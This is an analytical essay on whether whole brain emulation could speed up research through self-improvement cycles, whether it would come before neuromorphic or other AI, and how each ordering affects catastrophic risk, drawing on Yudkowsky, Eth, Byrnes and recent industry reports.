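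Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation, so 250 more would help, but that is far fewer than the millions of copies Shulman imagined in 2008. On these figures, the first emulations would not speed up research much, and a project with money to spend would do better to hire people.

If abstractions reduced both the memory and the arithmetic a hundredfold, the same one per cent of chips could run 5,000 emulations instead of 50. A higher-level description might also need less frequent updating. If each step could cover a whole millisecond, the speed limit would rise from five times real time to about fifty. Better understanding could therefore plausibly speed up research, which would in turn improve understanding, but this depends on reductions in memory and computation that nobody has yet achieved in a working model of any brain.

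More researchers also don't necessarily make research faster, because some discoveries have to wait for others. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chip generations twice as fast. He also mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. Faster researchers can make a series of discoveries in less time, and cleverer ones might reach the same result in fewer steps, so a gain in speed or intelligence could be worth more than an equal gain in numbers.

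### When do the cycles get shorter?

A simple model shows how these gains compete with rising difficulty. A project makes one advance at a time. Each advance multiplies its research speed by g, and the next advance takes d times as much work as the last. If a cycle is the time needed for one advance, then

length of next cycle = length of this cycle × d/g

Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months and each advance doubles research speed, so g is 2. If each advance is also one and a half times as hard as the last, d/g is 0.75, and the cycles take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75. If each advance is three times as hard, d/g is 1.5, and the cycles get longer even though research keeps getting faster. The last column of the table adds a two-month laboratory step to every cycle, which faster thinking cannot shorten.

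| Cycle | d = 1.5 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 1.5, with laboratory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 12 | 27 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 12 | 60.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 12 | 461 | 2.9 |
| First ten together | 45.3 | 120 | 1,360 | 65.3 |

When d is 1.5 and there is no laboratory step, the lengths add up to 12/(1 − 0.75), or 48 months. Taken literally, this means the project makes infinitely many advances in four years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out must slow the project down first. The project might run out of chips or things to improve.

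The result is very sensitive to g. If each advance halves the cost of an emulation, the project can run twice as many. But if research speed rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, g is about 1.4, not 2. With d still at 1.5, each cycle is about 6% longer than the last, so progress does not accelerate. Acceleration therefore depends on how well researchers work in parallel, as well as on how much cheaper emulations get.

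### Waiting for the experiment to finish

The laboratory step slows the project only slightly at first. By the tenth cycle, the researchers need less than a month to think but must still wait two months for the laboratory. They can't make more than six advances a year, however fast they become.

Yudkowsky discusses this as an objection to the idea that fast thinkers would rapidly transform science. Thinking twice as fast might let a mathematician prove theorems twice as fast, but astronomers would probably still be held up waiting for a telescope. He adds that cleverer scientists might learn more from data others had already collected, or ask better questions. In the model, this would reduce the number of experiments needed for each advance, which speed alone can't do.

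Brain research involves a lot of waiting. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. The essay on the AI transition allows another two to four months to scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare the emulation's behaviour with the mouse's. These delays matter mostly while researchers are still building the emulation. Once it works, they could look for abstractions entirely inside the computer, and would need living tissue only where they suspected that the emulation was wrong or incomplete.

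The project would still have to wait after each change, because an altered emulation has to live for a while before anyone knows whether the change was safe. An emulation running at five times real time gets ten months of experience in two months. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, just as giving a drug to more patients doesn't reveal its long-term effects any sooner. It does let the project test many changes at once, so each cycle might achieve more. But a change that builds on another can't be tested until the earlier one has passed.

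This wait could get shorter, unlike the time cells take to grow in a dish. If better abstractions raised the maximum speed to fifty times real time, ten months of experience would take about six days. The two-month limit would then apply only to work that needed new biological data, not to tests run inside the computer. The speed of the cycles would depend on how often researchers had to collect more data from real brains.

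### Savings that can be made only once

Updating synapses only when signals arrive would greatly reduce the arithmetic, but it would work only once. Updating the neurons would then be about 94% of the remaining arithmetic, so reducing the synapse work further would hardly matter, and the next large reduction would have to come from a different idea.

In the cycle model, a one-time speedup shortens every later cycle but does not change the trend. Suppose d is 1.5 and most advances don't speed up research at all, so that g is 1. The cycles would take 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and so on. Now suppose the first advance makes research ten times faster. The second cycle takes only 1.8 months, and the next four take 2.7, 4.1, 6.1 and 9.1 months. The project makes four advances in less than two years, and observers might easily believe that an intelligence explosion had begun. But each cycle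 after the second is longer than the one before, and the seventh takes 13.7 months, which is longer than the first.

To keep the cycles from lengthening, the project needs a continuing source of improvements, each of which helps to find the next. A way to simulate synapses with less computation is probably not such a source. A better method for finding abstractions might be, because researchers can use it again on the next region of the brain. A lasting improvement in the emulated researchers' reasoning might also be one, but only if it made further changes to their reasoning easier to find.

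Yudkowsky considers a sceptical argument of this kind about the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A sceptic could say that most of the gap comes from a single threshold, which our ancestors crossed when they could pass on knowledge through language and discoveries began to accumulate. No further change to the brain would bring that gain again.

He replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He also finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important thresholds. People still can't copy skills from one mind to another, for example, or rewrite their own brains. This is a good answer to the claim that gains must stop at the human level, but it gives no reason to expect the next gain to arrive sooner than the last, which acceleration requires.

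### How much does an improvement pay back?

Yudkowsky calls the central question the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves by using its latest improvement to look for more. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

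In Fermi's pile, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, and without them the average would have been below 1. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that the speed of growth depends on both the return on each step and the delay between steps, though Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium. Brain research could have a high return and still progress slowly if some necessary part of every cycle took months.

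He describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the total soon levels off. In "combustion", growth continues at a fairly steady rate, as it has in the world economy. In an "explosion", each round of improvement speeds up the next. Combustion corresponds roughly to the column of the table where g and d are both 2 and research speed doubles every year. An explosion would happen only if g stayed above d. A fizzle would happen if g kept falling towards 1, as McDermott suggested in his reply to Chalmers.

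Yudkowsky expects that a self-improving mind will either get stuck or take off, with little room in between. The cycle model seems to support him, since its cycles stay the same length only if g and d are exactly equal, but this is partly because the model keeps both numbers fixed. Suppose d is 1.5, the first advance doubles research speed, and each later advance multiplies it by a number 10% smaller than the one before (2, then 1.8, then 1.62). The first four cycles take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.9 months, which looks like the start of an explosion. Then they lengthen, and the eighth takes more than 14 months. By then the project has achieved something extraordinary without an explosion, because research is about fourteen times faster than at the beginning.

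### Evidence from evolution and from research

Yudkowsky's main evidence that d is not too large comes from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, so greater intelligence did not require exponentially more brain tissue. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this is a great simplification, and that what is hard for evolution may not be what is hard for an engineer.

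He makes a subtler argument from the energy that brains use. If bigger brains had brought little benefit, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew instead, which suggests that improvements in how they worked made extra neurons more valuable. For an emulation, this would mean that better abstractions and more computing power increase each other's value. The argument is plausible, but it concerns brains up to the human level, and the laboratory proposal depends on what happens beyond it.

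Studies of human research give a more direct idea of how quickly problems get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over roughly 21 doublings, so each took about 15% more effort than the last, on average. The paper also found that research was becoming less productive in farming and medicine.

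If d were only 1.15 for brain research, even a modest g would be enough. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about chips. Human researchers doubled the power of computers at a steady pace while their own brains stayed the same, so researchers who ran on those computers, and thought faster with each doubling, should reach each doubling sooner than the last. But Intel's researchers knew their goal and could measure whether they had reached it. Researchers looking for the principles of intelligence have no such measure, and the difficulty might rise far more steeply once they had found the easy ones. Later abstractions could instead become easier to find if many regions of the cortex use the same few principles.

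AI research is the closest existing case of a technology that helps improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that its current feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. In the cycle model, this means that g is still below d.

This finding counts only somewhat against premise 5, because it concerns feedback today, when AI systems do some of the work and people do the rest. An emulation of a good scientist could in principle do her whole job, which would remove the delays of waiting for people. But AI researchers can train a new design from the beginning and test it without waiting for a person to live through the results, and brain researchers would lack these advantages. If feedback is too weak even in AI research, we should have good evidence before assuming it would be strong enough in brain research.

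### Numbers that nobody has for brain research

Progress in collecting data about brains is well documented. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, tracing a neuron's connections cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers can also record about a hundred times as much information from living neurons as they could in 2008. Better tools have therefore more than made up for the growing size of the task, at least in small animals. However, these figures measure how quickly people can map and record a brain, not how quickly they can explain how it works.

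Nobody knows g or d for the work of explaining brains. Nobody knows how much faster research would go if emulated scientists had, for example, better working memory, or how much of the work could be done in parallel. The length of the unavoidable wait is also uncertain, because it depends on how long an altered mind must live before its makers can trust it. And g may differ greatly from one advance to the next, so even a good measurement of it for the first advance might not predict its value for later ones.

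Researchers could start to measure d without a human emulation. They could take the existing model of the fly's brain, replace one region after another with a short program that does the same job, and record how many hours each replacement takes. If the tenth region took the same team less time than the first, knowledge and tools would be improving faster than the difficulty was rising. The experiment would not measure g, because an improved fly brain could not help with the research.

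## Which would come first: brain-derived AI, a whole emulation, or AI built another way?

The laboratory proposal assumes that someone will finish a human emulation before other research makes it unnecessary. Developers might first build neuromorphic AI, which uses a few principles taken from the brain, or reach human-level AI by methods that owe little to neuroscience. Which comes first also affects the risk of catastrophe, because an emulated person, a neuromorphic AI and a trained language model might have very different goals.

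### Pieces before the whole

Salamon named three things an emulation project needs: computer hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She thought the neuroscience was most likely to delay a project, and that more research funding could speed it up. But progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more.

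*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that partial brain emulations will almost inevitably come before a whole one, and that AI developers will use them. The essay counts even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron as a partial emulation, along with the tools and knowledge for making such models. Some brain cells are rare, some regions are hard to reach, and some processes take days, so researchers will solve some problems years before others. Anyone who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one, and could probably do so much earlier.

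Suppose an emulation requires ten separate discoveries, and each is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 40 years. On average, the last one happens after about 36 years. If only one of the ten is useful to AI developers, it happens after 20 years on average and has a 90% chance of coming before the last discovery. If two are useful, the earlier one happens after about 13 years on average.

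This arithmetic favours brain-derived AI only if some discovery is useful by itself, as the fly's smell code was in a small way. It also treats all ten discoveries as equally hard. AI developers would probably most like to have the brain's rules for learning over days and weeks, but an emulation project may work those out last. In that case, brain-derived AI might arrive only shortly before an emulation.

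Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that an emulation requires more knowledge of the brain's details, while neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding. If engineers building neuromorphic AI don't know how part of the brain works, they can substitute their own algorithm that does the same job. Doing this in an emulation would make the copy less like the original.

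Eth also thinks emulation will probably have to wait for nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain at the scale of parts of a cell. Nobody had built such probes when he wrote, and neuromorphic AI might not need them. Emulation might not need them either if neurons' behavior can be inferred from their structure, as Zanichelli and colleagues plan to do.

### Keeping the pieces out of use

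An emulation project could try to avoid producing anything that AI developers want, for example by leaving out learning and copying only the fast electrical activity of neurons. But the result would be a frozen emulation, in effect a person who works properly for only a minute, which the essay's author expects to be about as useful as a language model.

The project's researchers might also copy a brain without trying to understand it. This would be possible in principle with a scanner that recorded every atom. In practice, they would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and they would then know how to copy small pieces. The author also doubts that so large a project could keep its methods secret for many years.

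Machine learning could fill in whatever the project failed to measure. The author objects that this would make the system more capable without making it much more human, because training a model to be useful is easier than training it to learn as a person does. Other developers could then combine the same pieces with machine learning.

One commenter replied that a sensible project would start with flies, then mice, then perhaps small primates, and that an emulated mouse would not become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author answered that the danger comes from other people, who could take the mouse's cortex, make it much bigger and train it. The human cortex has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Engineers often improve artificial networks by enlarging them, but nobody knows whether this would work for a mouse cortex.

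The same commenter pointed out that researchers can already read every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. This is a good reply to the idea that a detailed copy would reveal the brain's algorithms. It is a weaker reply to the idea that developers could use a piece of brain without understanding it, since they already use language models without understanding them.

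### A map of the brain's motives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Connectomics Seems Great from an AI X-Risk Perspective* (2023) that mapping brains would help safety more than it would help AI developers. In an exchange under the net-harm essay, he agreed that projects to create human emulations are probably harmful, but he still supported mapping brains.

He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a connectome shows a brain at only one moment, so a new map would tell developers little about learning that they couldn't already find out. Innate drives, such as the ones behind loneliness, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a different function. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year,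 and at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A connectome would help them choose which groups to study.

Byrnes expects the maps to help safety more than capabilities, because developers can probably build a capable AI without understanding human drives but would need to understand them to give a brain-like AI human motives.

The essay doubts that anyone can understand what a mind values without also understanding how it thinks. It is also skeptical of arguments that research is worth doing for safety even though it speeds up AI a little, because people have made such arguments before with bad results. Byrnes replied that this history is a reason to examine each argument closely, not to reject them all.

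Byrnes's case is stronger for a connectome alone than for research into how neurons behave, and that research is closer to what an AI developer would want. His view that the cortex is fairly uniform is also a hypothesis, and if much of human intelligence depends on how particular areas connect, a map of those connections could help developers more than he expects. Senge's tests of the fly's smell circuit offer a little support for Byrnes, since the real wiring did slightly worse than shuffled wiring.

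### A day or several years?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending another 100 million dollars on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The calculation combines two guesses. One is that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI. The other is that 100 million dollars is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant neuroscience. So the gain is

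0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The low and high guesses give 0.2 and 4 days.

The spending figure is unreliable because the essay puts the world's yearly spending on basic neuroscience at about half a billion dollars in one place and several times that in others. But even the lowest figure would raise the estimate to only about two days.

The 3% matters more, and it is based mainly on history. The essay's author thinks neuroscience contributed perhaps 20% of the major innovations in deep learning on a generous count, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing over the past five. This record may be a poor guide to a project that succeeds at something new, so the author also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscientists discover something that saves AI developers five years. This raises the 3% to 10% and the estimate to about two and a half days. But that estimate is an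 average, and there would be roughly a 1 in 700 chance of gaining five years and otherwise no gain.

The two essays can therefore both be right. One is about the average effect of spending 100 million dollars, and most such spending would probably produce nothing that AI developers want. The other is about a project that gets close to a human emulation, which would have to make discoveries that neuroscientists have never made. Someone deciding whether to fund a small project should give more weight to the average effect, and someone deciding whether to support a very large one should worry more about what would happen if it succeeded.

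The net-harm essay also argues that people who want an emulated person to protect the world from other AI must think she could do something other AI cannot. If so, the project would have put some of that ability into a computer before finishing the emulation. This argument is convincing against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less so against people who want them for their human values, because a leaked piece of cortex might add little to AI that was already more capable than a person.

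### Companies looking for the algorithm

Some investors expect neuroscience to contribute more to AI than it has in the past. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), citing Wired, reports that Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos. The net-harm essay quotes a neuroscientist at the company who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

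Flourish's main commercial aim is to make AI use less energy. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many neuroscientists think process information as units. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

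So far these are only aims. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the funding talks in April, and The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* noted during the fundraising that the company had no commercial product.

Flourish also plans to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices well before the expected breakthrough. Brains are good at continuous learning, but neuroscientists don't understand well how they do it, so success would be interesting. But if the model appears before the laboratory has produced much data, it will be weak evidence that studying brains helped. Outsiders could test this with ablations, as ARC Prize did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

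Researchers at The Biological Computing Co. (2026) stimulate living neurons, look for useful principles in the responses, and turn those principles into software for existing AI models. The company has released a public demonstration and says this approach doubled a small video model's score on one quality benchmark and made the model about 4.4 times cheaper to run. It tested the model with help from the firm that hosts the demonstration, and compared it with the original version. Comparing it with a version that engineers had optimised just as hard without neurons would show more clearly what the neurons contributed.

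Other groups are closer to emulation. *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (Vance, 2025) introduced Memazing, the company through which Seung is pursuing that goal. Something called a digital brain might not be able to learn, and it might not behave like any particular brain. If the argument about pieces is right, though, a company that wants to copy a brain needs many of the same tools as one that wants its algorithm.

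The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* proposes an institute with at least a billion dollars to study intelligence, partly by emulating cognitive function across a whole brain. The institute would fund some of its research by creating commercial spinoffs. Those companies might not work on AI, but an institute that depends on selling its early discoveries would find it hard to keep the dangerous ones secret.

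### How soon could anyone emulate a person?

Max Schons, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gave a personal estimate in an article released with it. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. The first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human emulation at roughly 2070 to 2100.

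Premise 1 of the laboratory argument probably requires more than Schons had in mind. The essay on the AI transition interprets his estimate as applying to a frozen emulation of a generic brain. An emulation that learns might take considerably longer.

Scanning a human brain would be slow because it is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. One electron microscope would need about 80 years to scan a mouse brain and 190,000 years to scan a human one. Twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, but scanning a human brain with current equipment would cost something like 100 billion dollars.

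A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The best current version would need about 900,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain. Some light microscopes collect images 56 times faster, but not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the detail of the current version, a scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps 4 billion dollars.

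A scan also destroys the brain, so a project that later discovers it should have recorded another protein can't scan the same brain again. Earlier work on small animals might not prevent this mistake, because emulating a human brain might require data that emulating a fish brain doesn't.

The update rules are harder to plan for, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find them. A researcher can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them to measure what changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Neuroscientists used roughly a hundred recordings to work out some simple rules about spike timing, but no one has tried to find all the update rules for even one type of neuron.

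### AI that nobody copied from a brain

AI systems built without copying a brain already do part of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

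The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

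An independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. So there is little independent evidence that AI systems can take over the judgement in research, but they can already do much of the practical work, whereas no emulation of any mammal does any research.

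The essay on the AI transition predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and concludes that emulation will almost certainly come later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a later date for AGI, 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. That is slightly later than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

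However, the comparison makes emulation look closer to winning than it is, because the institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could transform brain research or make an emulated researcher uncompetitive long before it meets that standard. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. AI built another way is therefore much more likely to come first than a human emulation that learns. Brain-derived AI could still come first, but only if brain research finds a principle before ordinary AI research does.

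### What could change the order?

AI systems might do the neuroscience that emulation requires. Experts mapping a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting software's tracing of each cell. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Narrow AI tools could eliminate most of that work, so they might speed up emulation without AGI coming first. They would help much less with working out the update rules.

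More advanced AI could design better experiments, but it could not make neurons grow faster. The essay on the AI transition estimates that if advanced AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about six months and could easily take more than a year. This includes 3 to 12 months to find the update rules, 2 to 4 months to check them in a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 of the faster microscopes, but manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year.

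AI might replace some laboratory experiments with detailed simulations of synapses. A simulated measurement now costs roughly $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. But the simulation provides more information, and better algorithms could make it far cheaper.

Salamon considered having a partly controlled AI create emulations, which would then design more advanced AI. Emulation could then arrive before the most powerful AI, but not before AI that can do research, because that AI would be creating the emulations. Its owners would also have to use it to emulate brains instead of improving AI directly, even though improving AI would probably benefit them sooner.

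A long halt to other AI development could also change the order. Suppose a halt is equally likely to collapse at any moment. The probability that it lasts T years is then

P = e^(−T/L)

where L is its average length in years. The essay on the AI transition uses a similar model, in which advanced AI already exists and people use it to finish an emulation in about a year. With an average length of one year, the halt would last long enough 37% of the time.

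A halt that began before AI could do this work would have to last much longer. If emulation then took 20 years, a halt would last long enough only 14% of the time if halts averaged 10 years, and about 61% of the time if they averaged 40. Most halts short enough to be politically easy would end before an emulation existed.

The halt would also have to stop people from building AI out of brain research. The net-harm essay argues that emulation research would undermine a ban from within, because it amounts to research on AI algorithms. A law can restrict very large data centres more easily than ideas that a few people can test on ordinary computers. Byrnes thinks governments are extremely unlikely ever to regulate researchers who publish small experiments.

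### What each order would mean for catastrophic risk

If AI built another way comes first, emulation research will probably have little effect on the risk, because powerful AI would already exist by the time people could experiment on emulated brains. The danger would depend on how people had trained and controlled that AI. Emulations could still be useful later, for instance to study how someone's values change over a lifetime.

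Eth agrees with Bostrom that the most dangerous order would be for neuromorphic AI to come first. He describes safety as following a J-shaped curve as designs become more like a brain. Safety falls at first because the designs get messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises steeply when a design is close to a copy of a person, because the design then also has human compassion and other human values. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the curve.

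The curve made more sense in 2017, when Eth could assume that programmers would design AI from the ground up. Language models are not designed that way either, so neuromorphic AI may be less of an exception than he thought. If Byrnes is right, developers might also be able to give neuromorphic AI some human drives, but they would have to understand those drives before someone built a powerful system without them.

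Eth would prefer emulation to come first. He expects those chosen for copying to be unusually ethical and intelligent, and he thinks psychologists could screen the copies for antisocial tendencies. An emulated brain would also be harder to improve quickly than a designed AI, so others would have more time to stop a dangerous emulation. The emulations could then help design more powerful AI carefully.

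Some of these advantages look smaller now. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about a thousand times faster than people, whereas the hardware estimates described earlier allow about five times faster. Eth also expects brains to tolerate small errors, but small chemical changes can alter what people want.

According to Eth, Bostrom leans towards building the more powerful AI directly, because getting emulations first would mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Say the direct route has a 30% chance of catastrophe, and creating emulations has a 5% chance. If emulated researchers then reduced the danger of the more powerful AI to 20%, the total for the emulation route would be

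1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

which is better than 30%. If they reduced it only to 27%, the total would be about 31%, and the direct route would be slightly safer.

A project that aims for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. If neuromorphic AI carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the emulation route would be worth trying only if the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI instead were below about 23%. According to the net-harm essay, a project is far more likely to stop partway, with some of the dangerous pieces built, than to finish an emulation.

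Eth hopes to reduce that chance by speeding up nanoscale probes, which would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Suppose neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 20 years, emulation in 22, and AI built another way in 30. Probes that brought neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six would put emulation first, in 16 years. But if AI built another way is only ten years off, it would come first with or without the probes.
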